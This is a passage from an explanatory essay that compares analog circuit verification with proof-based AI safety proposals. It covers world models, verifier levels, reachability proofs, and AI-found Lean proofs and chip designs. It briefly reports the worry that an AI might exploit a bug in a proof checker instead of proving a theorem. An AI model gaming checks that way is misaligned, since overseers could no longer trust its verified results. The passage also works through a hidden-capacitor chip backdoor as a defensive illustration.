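| Verifier (0–10) | Monte Carlo simulation | 3: tests with random conditions |
| Verifier (0–10) | Reachability proof for the phase-locked loop | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure |

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Ordinary analog practice is well below that level. The proof for the phase-locked loop meets the requirement, but only relative to a world model with exact capacitor values and no noise.

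A world model at level 4 would be a "sound abstraction" of physics, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do. Device models don't have this property, because some measurements fall above the fitted curve and some below. Engineers could replace the curve with a range, and a proof would then have to hold for the whole range. In the one-transistor amplifier, a 5 percent allowance would turn the current of 0.08 mA into a range from 0.076 to 0.084 mA, and the output of 1.0 V into a range from 0.96 to 1.04 V. But the 5 percent would come from measuring a limited number of transistors.

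Specifications are less of a problem for analog design than for AI safety. A gain of 45 dB is easy to state and measure, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a measurable substitute for it may fail once an AI optimizes for it. Circuit-sizing programs have the same problem on a smaller scale when they find circuits that pass every listed test but still don't work.

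### How far the comparison carries

Circuits should be one of the easier cases for this approach because they have few parts, engineers have studied their physics for decades, and factories measure them constantly. Even so, reachability tools struggle beyond about 20 state variables. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a household robot as one application, and its world model would have to cover different homes and the people who live in them.

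One proposal is to model people as a set of possible behaviors and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. This is the same technique as an enclosure, and it has the same drawback. A set wide enough to contain everything a person might do could leave the robot with no provably safe action.

The comparison is also weaker because analog specifications set performance limits that good designs often meet only narrowly, so small modeling errors matter. A safety claim may need only a coarse bound, which can be far easier to prove.

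Suppose an AI designs a device that must never draw more than 1 W, because it would otherwise overheat. The device gets all its power from a 5 V supply through a 10 Ω resistor. If it draws a current i, the voltage left for it is 5 − 10i, so its power is

P = i(5 − 10i) ≤ 0.625 W.

The maximum occurs at 0.25 A. If the supply is 10 percent too high and the resistor 10 percent too low, the limit rises to 0.84 W, still below 1 W. The proof needs no transistor model and covers every circuit the AI could put behind the resistor. It assumes that the resistor won't fail as a short circuit and that the device has no battery of its own.

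Many outcomes people want to prevent have no such simple limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world that a resistor can't control.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to physical machines. They add that the most serious AI threats involve people and other living organisms, which nobody can model accurately or measure well enough to know their starting state. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says one proof-based proposal, which depends on understanding what DNA does, would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

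One reply is to choose a property that is easier to check. The secure hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro describe could verify a cryptographic signature, so a DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that an approved authority had not signed. This check needs no model of biology, but it depends on people who can judge which sequences to sign and on hardware that an attacker can't alter.

The analog problem also arises in digital hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that hides a capacitor in a digital chip. Repeated use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. Suppose each use adds 50 mV, leakage removes 1 mV per microsecond, and the back door opens at 500 mV. A normal program that uses the instruction every 100 microseconds never opens the back door, because the charge leaks away between uses. A program that uses it every microsecond opens the back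 door on the eleventh use. The chip's digital model has no variable for this charge, so a proof that covers every digital state would miss the attack.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips so that sensors are guaranteed to detect a certain level of tampering. However, sensors contain analog circuits, which would need their own guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among their unsolved challenge problems, along with bounding the errors from modeling physical hardware as a computation.

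Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a thousand steps and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.9 percent. But the phase-locked loop described earlier has 27 million reference cycles per second, so even with an ε of one in a billion per cycle, the bound falls to about 20 percent after a minute.

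That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because modeling errors in circuits are seldom independent from one cycle to the next. If a capacitor's value is right in the first cycle, it will usually be right in the next billion. It would make more sense to estimate a single probability that the model is adequate for this circuit, but past accuracy is a poor guide to that probability when a program searches for designs that look good in the model. The equations in *NEMESIS2.0* were accurate to a fraction of a megahertz on random amplifiers but wrong by hundreds of megahertz on the first one the optimizer chose.

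Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument against preferring simulation, which relies on the same device models and tests fewer cases. But the critics' main objection, that a proof about the model doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave, remains unanswered.

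The two sides now agree on one use of proofs, verifying software. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a research program at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he said the program was turning to formally verified software for critical infrastructure such as power grids because AI was changing society sooner than expected and information technology gives researchers faster feedback. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk also broadly favors using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

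### Circuits that are easier to check

Tegmark and Omohundro call for research on hardware that is easier to verify. Analog designers already build some circuits that are easier to verify, mainly to cope with manufacturing variation. In 2005, for example, Vemulapalli and colleagues described filters that tune themselves on the finished chip.

If R and C in the RC filter can each be off by up to 15 percent, their product can be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.32 times its intended value. A designer could add switched capacitors with 32 settings, spaced evenly in percentage terms across this range, so that neighboring settings differ by about 2 percent. A digital controller then measures RC against an accurate clock and selects the best setting, which brings the product to within about 1 percent of its target.

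A formal tool can check the controller completely because the controller has a finite number of states. The proof now depends on the clock, the measurement circuit, and how closely the capacitors match. It no longer requires the factory's ±15 percent to be exactly right, since the controller can report a chip that falls outside its range. The new assumptions are easier to test, but they are still about analog parts.

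Digital phase-locked loops replace much of the loop's analog circuitry with logic. *Extending ACL2 with SMT Solvers* gives a partial convergence proof for such a loop. The oscillator was still analog, and the proof did not establish that its model was accurate.

Designing a circuit to be checkable has drawbacks. Calibration takes extra area and power, and the feedback loop it adds could itself malfunction. Some circuits can't be designed this way at all. The 240 GHz transmitter works so close to the limit of its transistors that no digital logic could generate its output signal.

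### What better provers would change

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their proposal in 2023, the best AI system they cited could prove 82.6 percent of a set of Metamath theorems, and they correctly expected rapid progress. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that people had certified it by the next day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

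Proof checkers have improved too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, raising the worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. In response, Breitner built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof. The proof-checking part of an output gate therefore works well.

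Formal proof can also handle continuous mathematics and large numerical calculations. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among formalized theorems. Before the full proof appeared, a project had verified the Riemann hypothesis in Lean up to a height of 10⁸. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the project's figures of 240 million lines and more than 240,000 processor hours.

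That is about 22 times the 450 days Yan and Greenstreet estimated for direct reachability analysis of the ring oscillator. Running the oscillator analysis inside Lean would add to the computing time, but it no longer looks infeasible.

More computing power alone wouldn't help much with larger circuits. With ten variables, 16 intervals each and ten minutes per box, the analysis would take about 180 billion hours, or 760,000 times as long as the Lean project. A better prover would have to find shortcuts, such as the three-part argument that cut the oscillator proof to 20 minutes. AI systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may well find many more such shortcuts.

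The obstacles in analog verification differ in how much such a prover could do about them:

| Obstacle | Could a better prover remove it? |
|---|---|
| Enclosures too loose to prove that a working oscillator starts | Probably, by finding a better argument |
| No proven limit on the error of a simplified circuit model | Often, because the netlist and the simplified model are both sets of equations |
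| No proven limit on a field solver's numerical error | Often, for the same reason |
| No proof that an arbiter always decides by a deadline | No, because the claim is false |
| A requirement missing from the specification | No, though an AI could suggest it |
| Device models or material values that don't match the chip | No, this takes measurement |
| Rare variations that the factory has never observed | No, this takes many more measured chips |
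| A finished chip that differs from its netlist | No, this takes inspection or testing |

Specifications can be wrong even in pure mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. In a passage that theHigherGeometer quotes, the post reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean accepted the code could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

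The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Two tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. A new chip has no vetted statement, so its designers have to write one, possibly with a thousand requirements, and someone has to check that it describes what they want.

### A digital chip for comparison

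*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) shows how much proofs can establish in digital design. In five weeks, Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and a RISC-V processor, which Hickey submitted for manufacture. No human reviewed the proofs or wrote any of the processor's hardware code.

Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to some of the hardware design. SAT-based equivalence checks then connected this design to the code that the chip tools read, and that code to the final netlist. In the first submitted version, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) came from designs that the kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from code that the agents wrote directly.

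Hickey's experience also suggests that proofs move errors to other parts of the work. In two weeks, the project logged 255 design errors, including claims with the wrong scope and problems in theorem statements, but no incorrect proof entered the record.

Hickey's method requires every unproved assumption to appear in the theorem statement. An assumption may remain unproved if it belongs to another discipline, such as semiconductor physics, which is Hickey's example. Leaving the physics unproved is reasonable in digital design, because each logic gate restores its signal and tolerates small errors in the physics, but not in analog design, where the behavior to be proved is the physics itself.

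Faster proofs also don't make chips arrive sooner. The manufacturing run closed to submissions in September 2026, and the vendor expected to deliver the processor in May 2027. An analog designer who needed chip measurements to justify a proof's assumptions would face a similar wait.
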